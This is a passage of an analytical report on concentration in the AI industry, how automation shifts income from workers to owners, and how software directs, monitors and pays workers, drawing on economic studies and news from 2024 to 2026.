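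Chinese companies add to the competition. In January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's latest one, though its final training run used far less computing power. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day. Other Chinese labs have since released strong open-weight models.

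Brennan and colleagues reply that cheaper models do not threaten the cloud companies. If computing power stays scarce, they control the supply. If it becomes cheap, people will use so much more of it that total spending still rises. Firms with popular products would also benefit, and shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day Nvidia's fell. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that even a crash might help dominant firms, because they could absorb failing rivals, as happened with the railways.

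Brennan and colleagues' argument is hard to test because the same firms win in every scenario, but parts of it can be checked. Quarterly spending on cloud services rose from $107 billion to $168 billion in the year to autumn 2026, so demand has more than made up for falling prices. The three companies' combined share rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025 and has changed little since. The argument was right about demand, but it is less clear that the incumbents are becoming more dominant, since they have only kept pace with a fast-growing market.

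The larger dispute is whether open models spread power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone does not. They accept that it lets people inspect, reuse and adapt a model. But anyone building a new one still needs computing power, data, and workers to label the data and correct the model's mistakes. Developers also mostly use PyTorch and TensorFlow, programming tools that came from Meta and Google. When outsiders improve these tools or build on a company's free model, the company can put the results into its own products.

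Companies also use the word "open" loosely. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires developers to release the code, the weights and information about the training data (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition, because Meta says little about their training data and makes its biggest competitors ask for permission to use them.

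Narechania and Sitaraman add that a free model does not reduce concentration in chips and cloud services, and that dominant platforms have used open-source software to entrench themselves in the past. Android's core code, for example, is free, but phone makers that want Google's app store have had to accept Google's terms.

These arguments are persuasive about who can build the next model, but less so about who can use the current one. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own servers for years, and the developer cannot raise the price, withdraw the model or read the doctors' questions. This gives the hospital real independence, though no influence over what the developer builds next.

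### Applications and default placement

Application developers often buy model access from a company that competes with them. A start-up that sells a coding tool may rely on a model from Anthropic, which also sells one. The provider can also "pull the plug at will", as Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* puts it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to its models at a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere, and the sale to OpenAI later fell through.

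But AI also makes it cheaper to start a company. The OECD notes that small teams can now do work that used to require large, highly skilled ones, and can use design and communication tools that only big firms could once afford. Many different applications can therefore exist even when a few suppliers dominate, although those suppliers could reduce that variety by copying them.

A new application then has to reach people, and most people use whatever is already on their phone. Android runs on about 60% of smartphones in the EU, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants* (2026). In July 2026 the EU ordered Google to give other companies' assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini. It also told Google to share search data with rivals, as Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reported. Default placement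 is a big advantage but not a decisive one, since ChatGPT became the world's most popular chatbot even though OpenAI owned no phone operating system, browser or search engine when ChatGPT launched.

### Agents as gatekeepers

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a table or comparing insurance policies. All the major AI companies have released agents for ordinary consumers since mid-2026. In November the Open Markets Institute published a report on them, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026). Colville (2026) explains the report's mechanism in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. The companies first offer the convenience of one assistant that replaces dozens of apps and websites, because they want people to shop, travel, read the news and deal with the government through it. If people then find it hard to leave, the assistant's owner can start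 to exploit its position.

Suppose a florist's customers used to walk in or find her website, but most now ask an AI agent to send flowers. The agent's owner can then demand a 15% commission. If she refuses, the agent will recommend another florist, and her old customers may never know. The owner could also use what it knows about each customer to charge the most that person would pay. Colville fears that the same position would let companies influence which political news people see and, in the extreme, coerce people by controlling their access to essential services.

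The evidence is mostly about what companies could do. The report counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the two companies' assistants, and marks which of them share data with the assistant or steer people towards the company's own services. This shows that Google and Microsoft have an advantage that a start-up cannot match, but agents are too new for there to be much evidence on whether the companies have used it to overcharge businesses such as florists. The best evidence of how such companies behave comes from older products. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search ranks Google's own shopping, flight and hotel services more favourably than those of competitors.

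Colville agrees that the risks are lower if users can easily change agents. But an agent that has learned someone's allergies, passwords and taste in hotels is hard to replace, unless the company that owns it must let the user take that information elsewhere. However, agents could also weaken many existing companies that profit from customers' inertia, because an agent can compare forty energy tariffs every month, which people rarely do themselves.

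Regulators also face a conflict between keeping phone operating systems open to rival AI agents and preventing a powerful agent from becoming a gatekeeper itself. Bostoen and Krämer distinguish these two problems in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* Forcing Google to admit OpenAI's agent to Android reduces the first problem, but it would add to the second if that agent became dominant. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that rules designed around today's big platforms could soon be out of date.

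In their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues count people's choices as consumers among the main things that keep an economy serving them. If AI agents make most of those choices and the agents' owners can steer them, this influence weakens even for people who still have jobs and money.

### Narechania and Sitaraman's proposals

Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that shape the market in advance, because they think antitrust cases are useful but too slow and narrow to rely on. Their main model is the law that has long governed railways, electricity and telephones. In AI, a separation rule could stop a cloud company from owning a lab that competes with its customers. A non-discrimination rule could require the company to offer every lab the same terms, and an interoperability rule could make switching clouds easier. They also propose a public option, in which the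 government would provide some computing power itself, and user-owned cooperatives. They favour chip subsidies that take account of market structure as well as security.

They reject the common complaint that AI changes too quickly to regulate, arguing that models change every few months but the layers beneath them are fairly stable. Two years later this looks right for chips and cloud services, which makes the case for regulating those layers stronger than the case for regulating models. A serious drawback of the proposal to separate cloud providers from AI labs is that it would cut off the money that paid for several of the leading labs, and it is not obvious who else would have provided it.

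### From market share to power over a society

A company can dominate a market without having much power over a society. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for that market is 10,000. Yet the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed it to sell those machines to China. An industry can also have a lot of political power without being concentrated, as farming does in many countries.

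Some of the evidence in *Artificial Power* blurs this distinction. Brennan and colleagues describe an Indiana law that exempts data centres from sales tax for up to fifty years. For a single large data centre, the lost tax on electricity alone could exceed $1.7 billion. But states also offer large tax breaks to car factories and sports teams, in markets with plenty of competition, so rivalry between states may explain the exemption better than the companies' market share. The report also blames data centres for a 37% rise in household electricity bills in Georgia, though much of that rise paid for fuel and for a nuclear plant that went billions of dollars over budget.

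To link concentration to power over a society, researchers would need cases in which a government or a public gave in to a company because it had no other supplier. They could compare governments that depend on one cloud company with similar governments that use several, and see whether the first group enforces its laws against that company less often. They could also check whether a company gets more of what it wants from politicians after a merger. Nobody seems to have done this for AI.

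In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. If the report was right, the American government had at least as much power in this case as Microsoft did. Researchers at the AI Now Institute worry about Europe's dependence on three American cloud companies for the same reason. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product, which it could do because email and word processing have good substitutes. A court or ministry that had built its work around one company's AI agents might find it much harder to switch.

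## How automation moves income from workers to owners

Data centres earn money for their owners partly by doing work that people used to do for wages. Suppose a law firm pays $40,000 a year for software that drafts contracts, and then hires one fewer junior lawyer, who would have earned $90,000. The software company and its cloud provider receive $40,000 of that salary, and the firm's partners keep the other $50,000 or pass it on to clients. Workers as a group may not lose, because clients with lower bills can order more legal work or spend the savings on something else. Economists have argued about this since at least 1821, when David Ricardo concluded he had been wrong to think machinery was good for everyone. The most influential modern account comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale.

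### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe production as a long list of tasks. A firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. In the simplest version of their model, firms spend the same amount on every task and machines do a fraction I of them. Wages are whatever firms spend on the remaining tasks, so the labour share is 1 − I. If output is Y and there are L workers, each earns:

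w = (1 − I)Y/L

Take an economy with 100 workers and an output of $10 million, in which machines do 40% of the tasks. Workers receive $6 million, or $60,000 each. If the machines' share of tasks rises to 50% and output stays the same, the wage falls to $50,000. Output would have to grow by 20%, to $12 million, to bring the wage back to $60,000. If machines did 90% of the tasks, output would have to be six times its original level to keep the wage at $60,000.

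For small changes and a fixed number of workers, the equation becomes:

Δw/w ≈ ΔY/Y − ΔI/(1 − I)

The first term is the productivity effect, the gain to workers when cheaper production makes the economy bigger and raises demand for the tasks people still do. The second is the displacement effect, the loss to workers when machines take their tasks. The displacement effect gets larger as automation proceeds, because 1 − I shrinks. Raising the share of automated tasks from 40% to 50% requires 20% more output to keep wages from falling, but raising it from 80% to 90% requires output to double.

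The productivity effect depends on how much money the machines save. When a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person, the worker loses the task and prices barely fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation and give self-checkout tills and automated phone menus as examples. Such a machine can therefore be worse for workers than one that does the same tasks far more cheaply.

In a fuller version of the model, new tasks that only humans can perform replace old ones that machines had taken over. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. If N marks the newest task and starts at 1, the labour share is N − I. When I rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and N rises from 1 to 1.1, workers still get 60% of income. The effect has been very large in the past. David Autor, also of MIT, and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 60% of American workers were in kinds of jobs that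 did not exist in 1940.

In *A Task-Based Approach to Inequality* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo link the fall in labour's share of national income over the previous thirty years to faster automation and a slower supply of technology that complements people. Official figures for American private business outside farming show labour's share falling from more than 60% around 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947, although Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as remarkably stable for over a century. Autor and other economists have attributed part of the fall to another cause, the growth of "superstar" firms, which have high sales but relatively few employees.

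The assumption that firms spend equally on every task is convenient but unrealistic. If software made bookkeeping almost free, most companies would spend less on it in total, even if they used more of it. They would spend the savings on things machines could not do, and the labour share would fall by less than the formula implies. If customers instead switched readily to whatever machines made cheap, the labour share would fall by more. The sixfold figure therefore illustrates the mechanism but is a poor forecast.

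Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning raised a more fundamental objection in 2019. If investors can keep building machines without driving up the cost of machines, competition pushes the return on them back down to the normal rate of interest. The owners then cannot keep the gains, and the average wage has to rise, though some workers can still lose. The proof is sound, but it assumes a steady interest rate and competitive markets, and Nvidia's profits suggest that the market for AI chips is not yet competitive. The result also covers only the level of wages, which can rise even as the labour share falls.

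### Industrial robots from 1990 to 2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) tested the model in *Robots and Jobs*, using data on robots that weld, paint, assemble and pack. They divided the United States into commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They measured each zone's exposure to robots by combining the growth of robots in 19 industries with the share of local people who had worked in each industry before the robots spread. A town that built cars was highly exposed because carmakers owned 38% of all robots.

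Acemoglu and Restrepo measured each town's exposure to robots by how fast its industries adopted them in European countries that were ahead of the United States. Comparing towns by American adoption rates could mislead, because American carmakers, for example, might have bought robots in response to bad labour relations, which could also have cost jobs directly. Using European rates removes causes specific to the United States, but not a shock that hit an industry everywhere at once.

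Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no robots. That amounts to about six jobs lost per robot. Some of the losses were in shops, construction and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Other parts of the country gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. After accounting for these gains, they put the national loss at 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages, or 3.3 jobs per robot. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of how the zones trade with one another.

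Several checks support a causal reading. The exposed zones had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived. The effect remained after excluding the car industry, and spending on computers and other equipment did not have a similar effect. Industries that adopted more robots also had higher productivity and a lower labour share, as the task model predicts.

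The total job loss was modest, however. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, or about 120,000 robots, given some 120 million workers at the start of that period. At 3.3 jobs lost per robot, that comes to roughly 400,000 jobs. Acemoglu, Autor and others have estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated at least two million.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) applied a similar method to Germany, which had far more robots per worker. They found that manufacturing jobs disappeared there too, but new service jobs made up for them. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employers, often in different roles, while fewer young people entered manufacturing.

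### Bargaining power and slow growth

Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson offer an explanation for such differences in *Power and Progress* (2023). When output per worker rises, firms may want more workers and bid up their pay. Acemoglu and Johnson call this the "productivity bandwagon" and argue that it requires two conditions, though people often assume it will happen anyway. First, the technology must make an additional worker more valuable to the firm. Automation can fail to do this, because a factory that replaces half its staff has higher output per worker without needing to hire anyone. Second, workers need enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains.

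Acemoglu and Johnson describe many historical cases in which one of these conditions was not met. The cotton gin made the American South much richer, and planters responded by expanding slavery. In Britain, according to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute workers' gains after 1840 partly to new industries such as the railways, which created many new tasks, and partly to trade unions, factory laws and wider voting rights.

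The timing is evidence against bargaining power as the main cause. British wages began to grow faster in the 1840s, when unions were still fairly weak, and most working men could not vote until 1867 or later. Allen argues that wages grew faster because investment finally caught up with the new technology, which is close to what Caselli and Manning would expect. Bargaining power is a more plausible explanation for the decades after 1945, when unions were strong in most rich countries and pay rose about as fast as productivity.

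Bargaining power also influences what firms automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo later argued that firms are especially keen to automate jobs that pay more than similar workers earn elsewhere, such as unionised factory jobs, because the firm saves the premium as well as the ordinary wage. Society saves less, because the premium was a transfer to the worker, not a real cost of production. Employers can also use software to weaken the position of people who keep their jobs.

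The sociologist Aaron Benanav thinks all this overstates automation's role. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he starts from the fact that employment growth equals output growth minus productivity growth. If factory output grows by 5% a year and productivity by 4%, factories add 1% more jobs. If output growth drops to 1% and productivity growth to 2%, they cut 1% of jobs, even though productivity is growing half as fast as before. Benanav argues that roughly this happened from the 1970s, when too many countries were building factories for the same world markets. Manufacturing growth slowed, and no other sector took its place in driving the economy. Workers lost bargaining power because jobs were scarce. Most could not afford to stay unemployed, so they took insecure and badly paid work.

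Benanav's best evidence is that productivity grew slowly in the 2010s, when fear of robots was widespread. If machines had been replacing people on a large scale, output per worker should have risen quickly. A good answer from Acemoglu and Restrepo is that "so-so" automation displaces workers without raising productivity much. They also estimated in 2022 that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure since 1980, mainly by reducing the relative pay of people who did routine work. Slow growth does not easily explain why those workers in particular fell behind. But Benanav could still be right about the total number of jobs, because the measured effect of robots on it is small.

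His argument would be harder to apply to a period of fast productivity growth. American productivity rose at an annual rate of more than 4% in the middle two quarters of 2025. Quarterly figures are volatile, so this proves little, but several years at that rate would be the growth he said was missing.

### Acemoglu's 2024 forecast

Acemoglu himself once expected AI to raise productivity only slightly. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated its effect on total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. About 20% of the work Americans do was exposed to AI, and firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Automation would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4% on average. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. He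 lowered this to 0.53% because the remaining tasks would be harder to automate than the ones researchers had tested.

The method is reasonable, but the numbers came from early experiments with chatbots and a study of computer vision. AI systems can now do long pieces of work that nobody would have given to a chatbot in 2023, so the estimates of both the share of tasks and the savings are out of date. The forecast also left out any effect of AI on scientific discovery.

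Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI could make people's expertise more valuable, for example by helping an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault. They think workers gain most reliably from new tasks, but that the industry has stronger incentives to build tools that replace people. Autor, long the most hopeful of the three, has suggested that AI could let people without elite training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and engineers. This would help nurses and paralegals, but it might lower the pay of professionals whose knowledge had been scarce.

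### Missing jobs in 2025 and 2026

The clearest sign of displacement so far is among young American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. The declines were mostly in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, and pay changed little.

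The 16% is a relative figure, so it does not mean that one in six young programmers lost a job. It accounts for changes that affected each employer as a whole. If a bank cut back on hiring because of high interest rates, this would affect both its programmers and its cleaners, and the comparison would mostly cancel it out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also got similar results after excluding technology firms and after excluding jobs that people can do from home, so neither a slump in Silicon Valley nor the offshoring of remote work fully explains the results.

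But the comparison cannot rule out that some other shock hit programmers harder than cleaners within the same firm. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few months after the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates sharply. Higher rates discourage long-term projects, and firms often hire young programmers to work on those. Researchers would learn more by comparing firms that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their need for staff.

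The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard observed adoption more directly. They linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no effect and ruled out average changes of more than a percent or two. However, their data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much, and Danish employers may react differently from American ones.

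*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report from the Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit RAISE US, updates the American figures to November 2026. RAISE US works on retraining and was founded by a former commerce secretary and a former governor of Indiana. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall in white-collar jobs comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

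Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, according to the report. The hiring boom is the weaker of the two explanations. If firms had only been correcting for hiring too many people, employment should have returned to its old trend, but it is now 4.5% below it. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace for another seven years.

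A narrower comparison in the report gives better evidence about AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it had barely changed. Even in this comparison, interest rates could explain some of the difference, because the industries that use AI most may also be the most sensitive to them.

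*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, reports nearly the opposite pattern. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to determine which were exposed to AI. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, while the highest earners had no significant loss. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay.

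The method assumes that wages in both groups of occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. That is doubtful for low-paid work. Restaurants and shops raised pay unusually fast when they were short of staff after the pandemic, and pay growth slowed once the shortage eased. We would therefore expect service workers' wage growth to slow after 2023 even without AI.

The two findings on employment conflict less than they appear to. If people aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation, a 16% drop among them lowers its total employment by only 1.6%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. Autor and Neil Thompson show that automation can push pay and employment in opposite directions, depending on which tasks it removes. When software took over the simple parts of accounting clerks' work, the remaining job required more expertise,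 so it paid better and fewer people could do it. Automation removed the expert parts of inventory clerks' work, so their job became easier to get but paid less. An average across hundreds of occupations will combine both effects.

Some employers may also be hiring fewer graduates because of AI they do not have yet. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, argues in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* that employers expect to automate many jobs soon and therefore see little reason to train new graduates. Kulveit and colleagues predicted this behaviour, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Jobs would then be lost because of what managers believe about AI, and hiring could recover if those beliefs turned out to be wrong. Levanon also gives a cause unrelated to AI, which is that the number of young graduates is growing faster than the number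 of jobs that require a degree.

Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some American office jobs. They do not show that it has reduced employment overall or whether new tasks will compensate, and none measures how much income has moved from workers to owners. In *Workforce in motion*, the consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) project that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million people may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce. These projections depend on assumptions about adoption, so they are much weaker evidence than the payroll records.

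### When machines can do every task

All of these studies describe economies in which machines still do a limited range of tasks. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked in their 2018 chapter what would happen if machines could replace workers completely. No employer would then pay a person more than a machine would cost to do the same work. As machines became cheaper, wages would tend to fall, and the gains would go to people who owned things that nobody could manufacture, such as land or a patent. These owners could in principle compensate the workers and still be better off, but Korinek and Stiglitz do not expect this to happen automatically. They consider taxes on such windfalls a way to fund the compensation.

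In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages might change during that transition. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires, and machines take on more demanding tasks as computing power grows. In their model, automation lowers wages by leaving more workers to compete for fewer tasks. Investment raises wages because each remaining worker has more equipment and is harder to do without. Wages rise as long as investment outpaces automation.

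The long-run effect on wages depends on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages can keep rising indefinitely. If the human brain limits how difficult those tasks can be and machines reach that limit, wages collapse, possibly somewhat before the last task is automated. Korinek and Suh simulate cases in which machines reach the limit in five years and in twenty. In the simulations, wages can look healthy until shortly before they fall, so a good employment report in 2026 is compatible with either outcome.

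In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies his and Acemoglu's approach to the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because the computing power is more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) summarised this as most jobs not being important enough to replace.

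In Restrepo's model, a person earns what it would cost to have computers reproduce the same work. He expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. But output grows with computing power while the number of workers does not, so the share of GDP that goes to labour falls towards zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise the precision of his definition and note that his striking predictions are about a world with abundant computing resources.

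Restrepo's model also shows when automation starts to threaten workers' influence as well as their income. In the simple task model, workers still have great leverage when machines do 90% of the tasks. They receive only a tenth of the income, but production needs every task, so a strike by all of them would stop it. Even a small group can have this kind of leverage. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of 62% over six years.

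After the last bottleneck has gone, output in Restrepo's model is simply the sum of what computers produce and what people produce:

Y = aC + bL

Suppose each unit of computing power and each unit of labour adds a fixed amount to output. If labour's share of income is 2%, a strike by every worker on earth would reduce output by only 2%, which owners could ignore.

The economists' mechanism becomes the economic part of gradual disempowerment when production can continue without human work. A falling labour share makes workers poorer relative to owners well before then, but the owners still need them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on owners no longer needing workers. In their account, unions lose leverage once employers can use AI instead, and a harmful industry can use AI to do the work that people refuse to do.

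The change could be gradual. Bottlenecks would probably disappear at different times in different industries, and the last few might give a small number of chip engineers or electricians enormous power while everyone else had little. Most workers could therefore lose their leverage before the labour share came close to zero.

Most economists of automation do not take the argument this far, partly because earlier predictions of this kind failed. Acemoglu and Restrepo opened their study of robots by recalling that John Maynard Keynes predicted "technological unemployment" around 1930 and that Wassily Leontief later expected labour to become less and less important. New tasks for workers kept appearing, so economists reasonably want evidence that the next set of tasks will be different. But the argument from history is weaker than it used to be, because earlier machines could not learn new tasks.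 A system that learned them as quickly as people do would eliminate the reinstatement effect.

Acemoglu and Johnson have another reason not to analyze full automation. They think companies and governments choose the direction of technology, and that treating full automation as the destination helps those who want to build it. This is a good argument against fatalism, but it leaves open what would happen if companies built such machines anyway, as several are trying to do.

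Economists also tend to judge an outcome by what people can consume. By that standard, Restrepo's economy could be a great success if people who owned no computing power received enough from those who did. Kulveit and colleagues would still call this relative disempowerment, however rich people were.

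## How software directs, monitors and pays workers

Workers can lose power without losing their jobs. An employer that knows how fast each person works, how little pay each would accept and who has been asking about a union has an advantage in any dispute, even if it still needs all of them. Researchers call software that assigns, monitors, rates, pays or dismisses workers algorithmic management. Companies developed it mainly in warehouses and in gig work, where people take one job at a time through an app, and now also use it in hospitals and offices.

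### From a recording to a penalty

Cameras in Amazon's delivery vans record how each driver drives, and software converts the recordings into scores. The scores help determine whether Amazon pays a bonus to the small firm that employs the driver. Drivers adjust their driving to protect their scores, the cameras record the new behaviour, and Amazon can change the scoring formula.

Some cameras in Amazon delivery vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and in 2022 the White House cited this as an example of faulty automation. The law professor Veena Dubal, in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), thinks these errors were the smaller problem. In her view, even with perfect cameras, the delivery firms that employ the drivers would depend on Amazon's bonuses to cover repairs and wages. Amazon would still owe the drivers no minimum wage or overtime, because it does not legally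 employ them.

Employers record more than driving. Burger King is giving cashiers headsets with a chatbot that tracks whether they say "please" and "thank you", according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Bussewitz (2026) reports in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* that managers at one clinic tracked the length of a pharmacist's appointments and told her to spend less time with patients.

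The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa writes about "the quantified worker", whose employer may log her keystrokes and collect data on her sleep and diet through a wellness programme. Ajunwa became interested in the subject while interviewing former prisoners. They had practised handshakes and eye contact for job interviews, but hiring software rejected them for a criminal record or a gap in employment before any manager saw their applications.

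Workers can rarely see how software reached a decision, and they have few ways to challenge it. New York City was the first to require annual bias audits of commercial hiring software, as Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype* notes. When the institute's researchers and their partners checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. The law let employers decide for themselves whether it covered their software. California recently passed four laws that begin to limit automated management, according to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*

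### Dubal's research on drivers' pay

Dubal's main subject is pay. She uses "algorithmic wage discrimination" to mean paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and detailed data such as location, behaviour and demand. The term also covers decisions about who gets which job, because a driver without a passenger earns nothing. It comes from "price discrimination", which means charging each customer the most they will pay, so it does not require bias about race or sex.

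From 2014 Dubal spent more than eight years with Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising around San Francisco. She went to their meetings and protests, joined their group chats and interviewed them. They described three ways in which Uber varied their pay:

- **Base fares.** Until 2022, a Californian driver's base fare depended on time and distance. Uber then switched to upfront offers without telling drivers how it calculated them.
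- **Surges.** Uber multiplies fares in busy areas, but drivers in the same area reported different multipliers.
- **Quests.** A driver might get a bonus of $50 to $200 for completing 100 rides in a week. Some drivers got smaller offers than others, or none.

Many drivers compared the work to gambling. One of them, Domingo, needed one more ride to reach 96 and earn a $100 bonus, which he had budgeted for groceries. He waited 45 minutes for it in a popular area, and suspected that Uber was giving rides to drivers who were further from their bonuses. Dubal recorded this complaint 28 times between 2020 and 2022. The drivers may be right, but selective memory could also explain some of the complaints, because people remember a long wait better when it comes just before a bonus.

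Uber has called the claim that it varies prices by profiling users "completely unfounded", and Dubal acknowledges that outsiders cannot check this. She also studied drivers who were already organising, and she joined some of their campaigns. Her research is therefore good evidence of how these drivers experienced the pay system, but weaker evidence of how the typical driver felt or how the software worked.

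In 2023, two brothers who drive for Uber opened their apps in the same room. The apps showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one brother slightly more (WFDD 2023). A company could arrive at such offers just by maximising its income, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a passenger pays $24 for a trip and the company can offer the driver either $13 or $16. From past behaviour, it estimates that Maria would accept $13 half the time and $16 nine times out of ten. Sam is behind on his rent, so he would accept $13 nine times out of ten and $16 slightly more often. If a refused trip earns nothing, the company can expect to keep:

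| Driver | Offer of $13 | Offer of $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.50 × $11 = $5.50 | 0.90 × $8 = $7.20 |
| Sam | 0.90 × $11 = $9.90 | 0.95 × $8 = $7.60 |

The company does best by offering Maria $16 and Sam $13. Sam earns less because he needs the money more, and over 40 such trips a week he makes $120 less than Maria. With a fixed commission of 25%, each driver would have received $18. Kala (2025) compares this kind of pay to the most extreme form of price discrimination, in which every customer faces a different price. In reality, a company can pass a refused trip to another driver, so refusals cost it less than in the table and it could offer both drivers less.

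### What British drivers' records show

The TUC (2026), Britain's federation of trade unions, argues that such pay makes it harder for workers to predict their earnings, contest them or negotiate together. In the TUC's view, the most comprehensive British evidence comes from researchers at the University of Oxford and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, who analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. The drivers had used data protection law to obtain their own records.

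Uber introduced variable pay in Britain in 2023. Over the following year, drivers' average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation. Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips the company took more than half. Of the 114 drivers with complete records for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

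Personalised pay may not be the main cause of the fall in drivers' hourly pay. It fell by 14% when waiting time is counted, but by only 3% when it isn't. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, which the drivers blamed on Uber recruiting too many people. Even if longer waits are the main cause, Uber still has power over the drivers, because it can shorten passengers' waits by having more drivers wait unpaid.

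### Levy's fieldwork with truckers

American trucking companies mostly pay drivers by the mile, and pay nothing for hours spent at a loading dock. Drivers therefore have a reason to keep driving when they are tired, and many used to falsify the paper logs that were supposed to limit their hours. In 2017 the federal government made electronic logs compulsory. Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, interviewed truckers at truck stops and met managers and regulators for *Data Driven*, her 2022 book about the change.

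The government required trucking companies to buy devices only to track how long people drove, but the companies could also use them to monitor speed, braking and fuel. In Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), Levy calls the mandate a "scaffold" for corporate surveillance. A review of her book in Jotwell says managers messaged a sleeping driver for an hour and a half because the log showed legal driving time left. When the driver replied that there was a bad storm, they answered that the Weather Channel showed a small shower.

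Electronic logging devices made truck drivers obey the limits on their hours. The most serious violations fell by more than half once the government strictly enforced the mandate to use the devices, according to MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* But *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019) found no sign that accidents fell. It compared small trucking companies with large ones, many of which already had the devices. Drivers at small companies seem to have responded by speeding, presumably to make up for lost time.

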